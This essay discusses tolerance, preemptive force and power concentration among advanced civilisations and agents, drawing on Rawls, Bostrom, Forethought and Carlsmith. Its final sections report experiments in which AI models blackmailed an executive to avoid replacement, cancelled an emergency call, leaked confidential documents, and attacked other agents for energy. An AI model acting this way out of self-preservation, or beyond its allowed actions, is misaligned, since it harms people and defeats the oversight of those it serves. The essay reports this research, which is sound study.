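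The watchers would fail Popper's test, because they have never spoken to us and so we can't have refused to listen. Before using force, they would at least have to tell us what they feared and see how we responded. This could be difficult across light years, and it would reveal their existence to a civilisation they thought dangerous. Sending a machine to deliver the warning would reduce that risk, since it needn't show where they lived.

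Rawls was more reluctant than Popper to act against the intolerant. In *A Theory of Justice*, he held that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others don't tolerate it, but that they need a further reason to restrict it. As Medina quotes him, they must "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institution of liberty are in danger. SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes a similar standard for limiting freedom of conscience, "reasonably certain interference with the essentials of public order". A 50 per cent chance of an attack centuries from now is a serious danger, but it doesn't meet that standard.

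When the condition is met, it permits restriction. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006) sets out Rawls's rule that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. If it gives some people less liberty than others, the arrangement must be one that those people could accept. Rawls was writing about the freedom of citizens, but his reasons also apply to war between civilisations. The members of a dangerous civilisation might accept confinement to their own star if they understood their neighbours' fears, and might agree that they would ask for the same protection. They could hardly accept extermination. Confinement also leaves them the rest of their liberty, and the agent can end it if the danger passes.

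Rawls's condition therefore supports trying to restrict a civilisation before destroying it. In his later *Political Liberalism*, he likewise writes that a society should restrain unreasonable and even mad doctrines so that they don't undermine its unity and justice.

Medina thinks Rawls is too hopeful. Rawls expected intolerant groups in a free society to lose their intolerance over time if they were too weak to impose it. Medina replies that living on the fringes of society may make them more extreme, and that they may keep the peace only until they expect to win. He blames the collapse of Germany's Weimar Republic partly on extremist groups that were free to compete for power. Rawls later held that a society may restrict political speech only during a constitutional crisis, and Medina objects that this could be too late.

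A confined civilisation might likewise become more hostile and secretly prepare to break out. This is a good reason to watch it closely and to act before it is ready to attack, but not to kill its people at the first sign of growth. Medina himself notes that the United States has survived a civil war and two world wars without permanently giving up free speech, and he favours balancing liberty against security rather than abandoning liberty.

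### When the protector becomes the danger

In the first example, an agent that had to choose between waiting and destroying would destroy any civilisation with more than a one in six chance of killing six others. An agent that misjudges the danger can itself meet that condition. Suppose it believes that one young civilisation in ten is dangerous, when only one in twenty is. It would put the chance that a fast-expanding civilisation was dangerous at 20 per cent, when the true figure was about 11 per cent. Out of every 1,000 young civilisations, it would destroy 380 harmless ones, more than the 300 that the dangerous ones could have destroyed if left alone. Its neighbours could reasonably put the chance that it would destroy six more at well over one in six, so a second protector with the same rule should destroy it.

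The protector could answer that it kills only dangerous civilisations, but its neighbours can't verify this if it never explains its judgements. They might hide or build weapons out of fear, and the protector might mistake these precautions for aggression. A protector that nobody could resist would be the most dangerous, because no one could stop it from acting on a wrong estimate.

A protector of diversity becomes a danger to the civilisations it protects when it acts on weak forecasts, destroys civilisations it could have warned or confined, and answers to nobody. It would be much less dangerous if it waited until an attack was almost certain and containment had failed, and its neighbours would then know how to stay safe.

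A protector that confined some of the civilisations it feared, instead of destroying them, would also forecast threats better, because it could see how many of them ever tried to attack anyone. An agent that always strikes first never learns whether the civilisations it destroys early would have stayed harmless, so it may repeat the same mistake for millions of years.

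## Threats from within a society

An advanced agent that is a society rather than a single mind may face danger from its own members, even if it has no rivals or dangerous neighbours. Its members will want different things, and a few may want something terrible. The danger depends on how much harm technology lets one member do. A society that tolerates every way of life when one angry person can kill only a few others may stop tolerating some of them once one person can destroy a city.

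### When a few people can destroy everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one through luck, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it.

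The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Fortunately, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which it needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but somebody would work out the secret anyway. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the more optimistic version of this history, people abandon many cities and give up electricity, and the authorities may execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials.

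Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

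A large population with widely varied motives is dangerous because somebody in it will be willing to do almost anything. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation, even if doing so badly harmed them, the *apocalyptic residual*. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 among eight billion people. They could devastate the world if it were very easy to destroy a city, or even moderately easy to release a germ that killed billions.

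Some black balls would be dangerous even in a society without fanatics. If a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, ordinary governments might strike out of fear. If a profitable activity did a little damage each time, billions of people could together cause a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Scientists could also cause a disaster by mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Even a society whose members all thought alike could have such an accident.

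One gentler response would be to improve people's motives, but Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from them by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents a disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent.

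### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need far more effective policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. An AI works out what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, in total less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

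He expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate system. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and that the system detects 99 per cent of them but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. To flag only a hundred per plotter, it would have to flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

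The system would still miss 80 of the 8,000 plotters. A civilisation might survive them if each could destroy only one city, but not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions. To have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system would need about a 99.991 per cent chance of stopping each one.

False alarms from automated surveillance would probably affect people with unusual habits most, since a machine can more easily recognise an ordinary routine as harmless. A minority's way of life could disappear even if no law banned it, because its members would learn to avoid attention. Bostrom himself warns that constant surveillance might make people blandly conventional, and that an intolerant majority could use the system to impose its views.

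Policing within each state might not be enough either. If one country refused to watch its citizens because it valued their privacy, a single attacker there could endanger everyone, so other countries might demand the power to overrule it. A world government could overrule such a country and also stop states from attacking one another. But Bostrom warns that it could reduce useful differences between states and create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology took hold in the only government, that government might never allow an experiment that showed a better way to live.

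He doesn't say whether these dangers outweigh the benefits. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to prevent devastating conflicts between states. A society could use that power against mass murder while leaving people free in their religions, arts and family lives. However, the power doesn't have to be legitimate for his argument to hold. A superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

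Restraint is harder because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days. A society that wanted protection would have to build the system before it knew whether it needed one, and then trust whoever controlled it.

### How many people should hold power

A society could also concentrate power in a few people without changing anyone's values. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this in *The value of moral diversity* (2026). AI could help a small group carry out a coup, or replace workers and concentrate wealth among the owners of capital. Either would probably reduce moral diversity, because fewer value systems would shape the future.

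Forethought estimates that about 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do today. The estimate assumes that there is a correct set of moral values, and that the value of a future grows in proportion to the resources devoted to them. The model, which Forethought credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill, has these types of people:

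| Type | What they want | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bodhisattvas | To follow the correct values, which here means filling the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings | 1 in 4 to 1 in a million |
| Rivals | To use the same resources for something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves | Probably within a factor of 10 to 1,000 of the bodhisattvas' share |
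| Easygoers | A good life nearby, with little interest in distant galaxies | Most people |
| Destroyers | Something that would wreck most of the future's value | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million |

The range for bodhisattvas comes from multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people might be committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those might reflect on their values in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those might have the right moral intuitions to begin with.

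Suppose the powerholders auction off the universe. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the rest cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally wealthy, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential value. In a small group of powerholders, each additional person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to contain both bodhisattvas and rivals, adding people makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

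On these assumptions, Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 100,000 to a million of them. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, adding powerholders stops helping at a lower number. If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

Large groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose a person's welfare is x + my, where x is spending on that person's own favourite cause, y is total spending on a shared good, and m is how much the person values the shared good compared with the favourite cause. If N people all agree to fund the shared good, they benefit only if N is more than 1/m. For example, if m is a thousandth and everyone gives up 1 unit, each person in a group of 100 gets back only 0.1 and would refuse the deal, while each person in a group of 10,000 gets back 10. Forethought guesses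 that m lies between one in a million and 1, so this benefit also levels off at about a million people.

More powerholders won't help if the new ones form a bloc. In an example adapted from Forethought, ten people from ten nations each value a shared good at 11 per cent of their favourite cause, and their own nation's glory at 80 per cent. If all ten fund the shared good, each gets 1.1 for every unit given up. If ten more people join, all from one of those nations, its eleven members would get 8.8 each by funding national glory together, but only 2.2 if all twenty people funded the shared good. Without the bloc, the other nine would get only 0.99 each from the shared good, less than the unit each gave up, so nobody would fund it.

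Other benefits come from argument. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, and Forethought thinks that having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one would solve most of this problem. A rare value system may also contain an insight that everyone else has missed, which somebody with power could develop and persuade the others to accept. For this reason, adding powerholders remains useful up to about 10,000 people. Beyond that, at least one powerholder would probably have asked an AI to search every known value system for insights.

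### What destroyers change

Destroyers might start a wasteful race to colonise space, or trigger a decay of empty space that physicists think might be possible and that would destroy everything it reached. They might also threaten to do this to extort concessions. When Forethought adds destroyers to the model and assumes that a single one would reduce the future's value to zero, increasing the number of powerholders helps only up to about 10,000.

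The formula below is a simplification made for the present discussion and is not Forethought's own. Let p, q and d be the rates of bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers among N powerholders. Then

expected value = p/(p + q) × (1 − e^(−(p + q)N)) × e^(−dN)

The first term is the average share of resources that bodhisattvas get if there are any bodhisattvas or rivals. The second is the chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival, and the third is the chance that there are no destroyers. A value of 1 would mean that the future was as good as it could be. In the table, p and q are both one in 10,000.

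| Powerholders | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 26,500 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the middle column, the value peaks at 0.48 with about 26,500 powerholders and falls to 0.18 with a million. The best number of powerholders is about 5,500 if one in 10,000 people is a destroyer, and about 49,500 if one in 100 million is. If all eight billion people held this power, even the lowest rate would imply about 80 destroyers.

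This argument against sharing power widely depends on one person being able to ruin everything. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, because other powerholders could probably foresee the danger. They might, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment that others could verify. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that a lone destroyer could succeed, and one person in a million is a destroyer. The expected value is about 0.50 with 26,500 powerholders, 0.47 with a million and 0.45 if everyone holds power. A society would therefore gain much more by making sure that nobody could ruin everything alone than by taking power away from most of its members.

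The estimate also leaves out reasons to share power. Concentrated power is unfair, people often obtain it illegitimately, and those who seize it may be worse than average. If the correct values have diminishing returns to resources, diversity is probably worth more. Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the models suggest. The results are very sensitive to the guessed rates, and a few people who seized power together would probably be much more alike than the model assumes. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important, since the gains from diversity are greatest when very few people would otherwise hold power.

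A weaker civilisation would have a similar interest in who ruled its powerful neighbour. If one powerholder in 10,000 wanted to protect it, a group of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a protector, and a group of 26,500 a 93 per cent chance. A protector with a small share of the wealth could then buy the civilisation's safety, as long as nobody else wanted its territory very much.

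### Spreading out

The philosopher Phil Torres argued in 2018 that moving apart would worsen the problem of living with people who want different things. Torres expects that space colonists would evolve into many species with different minds, cultures and religions, and live in constant fear of attack. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion about delaying colonisation, "the longer the delay, the better". The political scientist Daniel Deudney has also warned that societies which spread through space could become threats to one another.

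Torres extends the Hobbesian trap to a civilisation's own descendants. Colonies far apart could not easily share a government, and as they diverged they would find it harder to read one another's intentions.

Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, a delay that Ćirković compares to communication delays in ancient empires. Only colonies across the galaxy or beyond would be as isolated as Torres fears, so settlers on Mars needn't become a separate and hostile species.

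Ćirković also thinks that wars between stars would rarely be worth fighting. The attacker would need an enormous expedition, the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to steal, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Torres describes weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy. It would also take tens of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare.

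These are good reasons to doubt that colonies would fight over resources. They apply less to a colony that attacks out of fear, since it may want only to destroy its neighbour. Ćirković expects that minds which no longer reproduce biologically would leave behind the aggression that natural selection gave us. He mentions a society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where copying a mind is so easy that nobody needs to compete to have descendants.

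Ćirković does not think staying on Earth would be safer. Advanced technology will probably make minds and bodies more varied there too, and enemies would be much closer together. Preventing dangerous variety would therefore mean suppressing it on Earth as well. He finds this repugnant, and blames many of history's worst crimes, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, on attempts to impose uniformity. Variety and attempts to suppress it can both lead to violence, because people often persecute those who differ from them out of fear, as governments have done in wartime, and this fear can kill more people than the variety itself.

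A civilisation that stays on one planet leaves the rest of the universe to others. If aliens exist and Torres is right about how colonies behave, it would be an easy target. It would also have to stop every breakaway group from leaving to found colonies, which would require permanent control over its members.

### Values that spread at any cost

Ćirković's hope that advanced minds will escape natural selection is hard to reconcile with another part of his reply. He argues that a being that wanted as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted paperclips, and so leave more descendants. That is natural selection acting on values instead of genes. He finds this reassuring because it would remove pointless goals, but it might also remove kindness.

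The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this danger in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes it from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. The parties to an arms race would all prefer to stop, so they have a reason to make an agreement. He worries more about beings that would refuse any agreement because they like competing.

People who hope that good values can compete often rely on what Paul Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. On this assumption, good values are no handicap, because someone who wants a universe of happy beings can gather resources in the same way as a paperclip maker and make happy beings at the end. Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a *locust*, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Somebody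 who wanted the galaxy for another purpose could not copy this strategy without defeating that purpose, and would lose the race if they saved the galaxy.

Small advantages in growth add up. Suppose locusts begin with a millionth of a society's resources and grow 1 per cent more than everyone else in each round of expansion. They would own half of everything after about 1,400 rounds, and might get there much sooner if they could also take what others already held.

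A good agent could have other disadvantages. It might refuse to lie or use forced labour, stop to consider whether its plans were right, or spend resources on protecting fragile humans. It might also take care that its descendants kept its values, while a competitor sent out copies without worrying about how their values might change.

Whether locusts would win depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. If defenders have a strong advantage, locusts can seize empty galaxies but not occupied ones. One commenter on the talk puts the chance of such an advantage at about 80 per cent, and concludes that leaving locusts free would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

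He also considers whether a universe of locusts would be as bad as it sounds. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that intelligence might make them conscious. Competition might also produce a huge variety of creatures, as it has on Earth. But he doubts that competition would favour concern for the weak. A locust would value another civilisation only if that civilisation helped it to grow.

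Values can change under competition even if nobody sets out to be ruthless. Assadi gives the example of agriculture in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although few people would have chosen this for humanity.

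Assadi thinks that digital minds could go through a similar process much faster, because they would be easy to copy and modify. Those that worked harder or feared failure more might replace the others. In an extreme case, digital minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. He uses Allan Dafoe's term *value erosion* for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. But a future that nobody chose would not necessarily be bad, since evolution has also produced much that we value.

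### Preventing the race

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could choose its future unless at least one of three things happens. A world government might forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers might agree to avoid them, or defence might become so strong that a society could ignore its competitors. The chance that humanity doesn't choose its future is then at least

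P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If these three chances were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, to use illustrative figures, the result would be 21 per cent. Dismissing the problem takes a lot of confidence, because for the result to fall below 1 per cent with all three chances equal, each would have to be under about 22 per cent.

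Agreements can work without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because anyone who found another boat in his spot would complain.

Advanced societies might instead build machines to enforce their treaties. Each side would then have to trust a machine that the other had helped to build. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code for checking nuclear warheads. The code looked legitimate but let a state pass off fake warheads as real. The winning program did this by changing how much data it analysed. Societies that wanted to cheat over locusts or weapons would have even more reason to hide such a trick.

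A strong defence would protect variety with as little control as possible. A society that relies on distance for protection loses that protection if someone finds a better way to travel. Assadi notes that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. They lost this protection when sailors learned to cross the ocean.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over locust-like values, despite the danger of tyranny. A society might forbid people to create locusts, or limit how fast anyone could reproduce, arm themselves or colonise space. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Those already in power could see any new way of life as an emerging threat, even one that was harmless or better than theirs.

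### Rules that no one can change

A singleton might prevent both destruction by a few people and unwanted competition, but only while it lasted. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the Earth's remaining habitable lifetime. Preventing these dangers permanently might require *lock-in*, a state in which a set of values or institutions can no longer be changed.

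Human institutions drift because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, citing work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains why advanced AI might not have this problem. AI systems need not age and could use error-correcting copies to preserve very detailed information about what their makers valued. If an AI's goals did drift, it might be possible to restore an earlier version.

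The same technology could preserve very different rules. AI guards could enforce a constitution that let every society live as it wished within its territory, even if a majority later changed its mind. Or the first ruler might have them impose a single religion or ideology forever. Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no outside world to remind people of alternatives. It could also stagnate without any risk of a rival overtaking it.

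Even well-meant uniformity is dangerous if the shared values contain a mistake. Suppose each of ten societies has an independent 30 per cent chance of making a terrible moral error, such as failing to notice that some of its workers can suffer. If all ten adopt a single set of values, there is a 30 per cent chance that they all make the error. If they choose separately, the expected number in error is still three, but the chance that all ten make it is about six in a million. The societies that avoid the error can notice it in the others and argue against it, if the rules still allow anyone to change.

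That advantage disappears if one society's error can destroy the rest. Suppose each society has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe that kills everyone. Ten societies then have about a 10 per cent chance of all dying out, while a single society has a 1 per cent chance. A society that wants to keep its variety therefore has a strong reason to make mistakes less likely to spread, for instance by controlling the few technologies that could kill everyone and leaving other choices alone.

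A constitution could forbid attacks and the creation of locusts while protecting all other ways of life. Its drafters would have to decide how much growth made someone a locust and what counted as an attack. Limits that were too loose might let a dangerous group escape, while limits that were too tight could outlaw harmless people for ever. Allowing amendments would let later generations correct such mistakes, but it would also let a future majority remove the protection.

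Civilisations outside the agreement would be in a weaker position. If the original rules left out a young civilisation and no one could change them, that civilisation could not gain protection later, even by persuading every member that it deserved it.

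## What humans and present AI systems do under threat

The behaviour of human societies and present AI systems can refute sweeping claims about how the powerful treat the weak. For example, the powerful don't always exploit the weak if one government has left a weak people alone for decades, and a civilised society that locks up harmless citizens is a counterexample to the claim that such societies never do. Such cases can also suggest what changes a decision, such as how much the protector must give up or who has the power to declare an emergency. But we can't use them to estimate how often an advanced agent would spare others, because these societies and systems are far weaker than the agents discussed so far.

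Human governments have always had rivals, and none has been secure for a million years, so an old civilisation might be much calmer than they are. Language models learned from human writing, so a model that acts like a frightened person may only be repeating what people have written about frightened people, and it is not independent evidence of how minds react to danger. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a rate measured in 2025 may not hold for a model released in 2026.

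### Danger and conformity

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues studied whether nations with a dangerous past are less tolerant. They asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how far they agreed with six statements, such as that people in their country strongly disapprove when someone behaves inappropriately. The answers were used to score how *tight* each culture was, meaning how strong its norms were and how little deviance it tolerated. Pakistan, Malaysia and India were the tightest, and Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary were the loosest.

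Nations that had faced more danger tended to be tighter. Tightness had a correlation of 0.41 with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and 0.36 with how common infectious diseases had been in the past. The correlation with population density in 1500 was much stronger, at 0.77. Past territorial threats account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in tightness (0.41 squared). Israel, for example, was one of the looser nations despite having faced many threats.

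Thirty-three nations is a small sample, and the respondents were mostly students and workers who may not have been typical of their countries. Neighbouring nations also share much of their history, so they aren't independent evidence. In 2023, Scott Claessens and colleagues reanalysed a dozen published correlations across nations. After they allowed for shared ancestry and geography, half of the correlations were compatible with no relationship. Even if the link between conflict and strictness is real, strict societies might get into more conflicts, rather than becoming strict because of them.

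The study is about how societies treat their own members, so it bears mostly on moral diversity. If danger does make societies stricter about social norms, a civilisation with a hostile rival might start to suppress unusual ways of life at home, even those unrelated to the rival.

### A supposed threat from within

In February 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor the previous December, President Roosevelt signed an order that let the US Army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government held most of them in camps. About two-thirds of those removed were American citizens.

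Congress later set up a commission to investigate. Its report, *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any Japanese American or Japanese resident of the West Coast. The commission concluded that military necessity did not justify the removal, which it blamed on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, but it never removed German or Italian Americans on the same scale.

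Even to meet Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter, about 1,200 of the 120,000 people of Japanese descent interned in the United States during the Second World War would have had to be plotters. General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a disturbing sign that it would come. By that reasoning, nothing the prisoners did could have cleared them. An advanced agent would be equally hard to reassure if it took a young civilisation's peacefulness as a sign that it was hiding hostile plans.

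Hawaii is a useful comparison because it had actually been attacked. About 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than a third of the population, and the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of them, partly because the islands' economy could hardly have functioned without their labour. In the rough sum for sparing others, the value of I was much higher in Hawaii than on the West Coast. The military governor also put p lower, because he was less inclined than DeWitt to believe rumours of disloyalty.

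According to the commission, senior War Department officials had concluded by the spring of 1943 that excluding loyal citizens was no longer necessary, but the government did not lift the exclusion until after the presidential election of November 1944. In 1988, Congress apologised and gave each surviving detainee $20,000. An agent that confines others because it can release them once the danger passes may also be slow to do so. Still, the government could release and compensate the detainees, which it could not have done if it had killed them.

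### Protection with an exemption

Societies sometimes protect something by law and state in the same law when that protection can be given up. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are unlikely to threaten the survival of a listed species. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it endangered a small fish, the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, that can grant exemptions.

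The committee normally has to weigh a project's benefits against the alternatives. However, if the Secretary of Defense finds that an exemption is necessary for national security, the law requires the committee to grant it, even if it doubts that the danger is real.

For more than forty years, no secretary used this power, and the committee seldom used its own. In 1979, the committee refused to exempt the Tennessee dam, but Congress soon overruled it with a separate law. The committee allowed a dam in Wyoming on conditions meant to protect the whooping crane, one of the species in Weitzman's study. In 1992, it exempted 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon from protections for the northern spotted owl.

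This record suggests that an emergency exemption needn't destroy a protection, but it leaves out the other ways of avoiding the Endangered Species Act. Since 2005, another law has let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive environmental laws to build barriers on the Mexican border, and administrations of both parties have used it to waive the Act.

In March 2026, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, invoked the national-security exemption for oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, and the committee granted it. The Gulf is home to Rice's whales, of which probably fewer than 100 remain. The whales threatened nobody, and the danger was a possible loss of oil. A weaker civilisation that relied on a similar promise of protection would need to know who could declare an emergency and whether a shortage of resources would count as one.

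### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Some states have held back from using force when they could easily have used it. The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and attack most people who approach. India stopped sending expeditions to befriend them in the 1990s, and it forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of the island. After the tsunami of 2004, it sent a helicopter to see whether they had survived, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India didn't punish them for either attack, and the police gave up trying to recover the missionary's body.

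Brazil has had a general policy against contacting isolated peoples since 1987. Earlier contact had often killed a large part of a group through disease. The government protected about 8,000 hectares of forest, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Brazil's land, for the last survivor of one group until he died in 2022.

That is a much larger share than the billionth that a secure AI might be willing to give up to provide for humanity, and the man was of no obvious use to the government. But neither he nor the Sentinelese could endanger the state that protected them. India would probably not leave an isolated people alone if they had a weapon that could destroy Delhi.

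Brazil's policy also came too late for most of the man's people, whom settlers and ranchers had apparently killed in earlier decades. Illegal miners and loggers still enter the territories of isolated groups. A powerful society can sincerely adopt a rule of non-contact and still fail to enforce it on its own members, which is the splinter-group problem on a smaller scale.

### AI systems facing replacement

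Researchers can expose AI systems to fictional threats and repeat the test hundreds of times. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such tests on 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant that read and sent emails for a fictional company. From the emails, it learned that an executive planned to replace it later that day and that he was having an affair.

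The researchers wrote the story so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to avoid replacement. In the first version, they also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. In the second, they gave it no goal and told it the replacement had the same priorities. In a third, more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. The table shows the results for six of the models, from 100 runs in each version.

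| Model | Blackmail, with a conflict of goals | Blackmail, replacement only | Cancelled the call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models were reacting to their situation and not simply using any secret they found. Many of them wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it. An order not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

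The two blackmail columns separate two motives that people often confuse, defending a goal and defending oneself. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive only when its replacement would have pursued a different goal, so it may have been defending only the goal. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive even when its replacement would have carried on the same work. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behaviour came from a wish to survive, a mistaken belief that the company needed the model, or suspicion of what the emails said.

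Models also acted against their company when they weren't threatened. In another test, Anthropic assured the models that nobody would replace them, but gave them a goal that conflicted with the fictional company's new direction. Every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 84 per cent of runs when told to promote individual autonomy, but in 2 per cent when told to put ethical principles first. This is some evidence that an agent's values can restrain it in a conflict, although the ethical goal restrained the model only because someone had put it in the instructions.

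### AI systems short of energy

Anthropic's models could harm only a human. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied whether models would harm one another when there wasn't enough energy for both. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which creatures gather food on a grid. A language model controlled each creature and chose whether to move, stay, breed, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. A creature that ran out of energy died, but the researchers never instructed it to survive.

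When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o's creatures shared it often and attacked occasionally. For a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two creatures side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. Moving used 2 units and staying still used 1, so neither could last long without the other's energy. They ran the test both with the ordinary instructions and with an extra sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

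| Model | Attacked | Attacked, if told it was a game | Shared | Shared, if told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests there were only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

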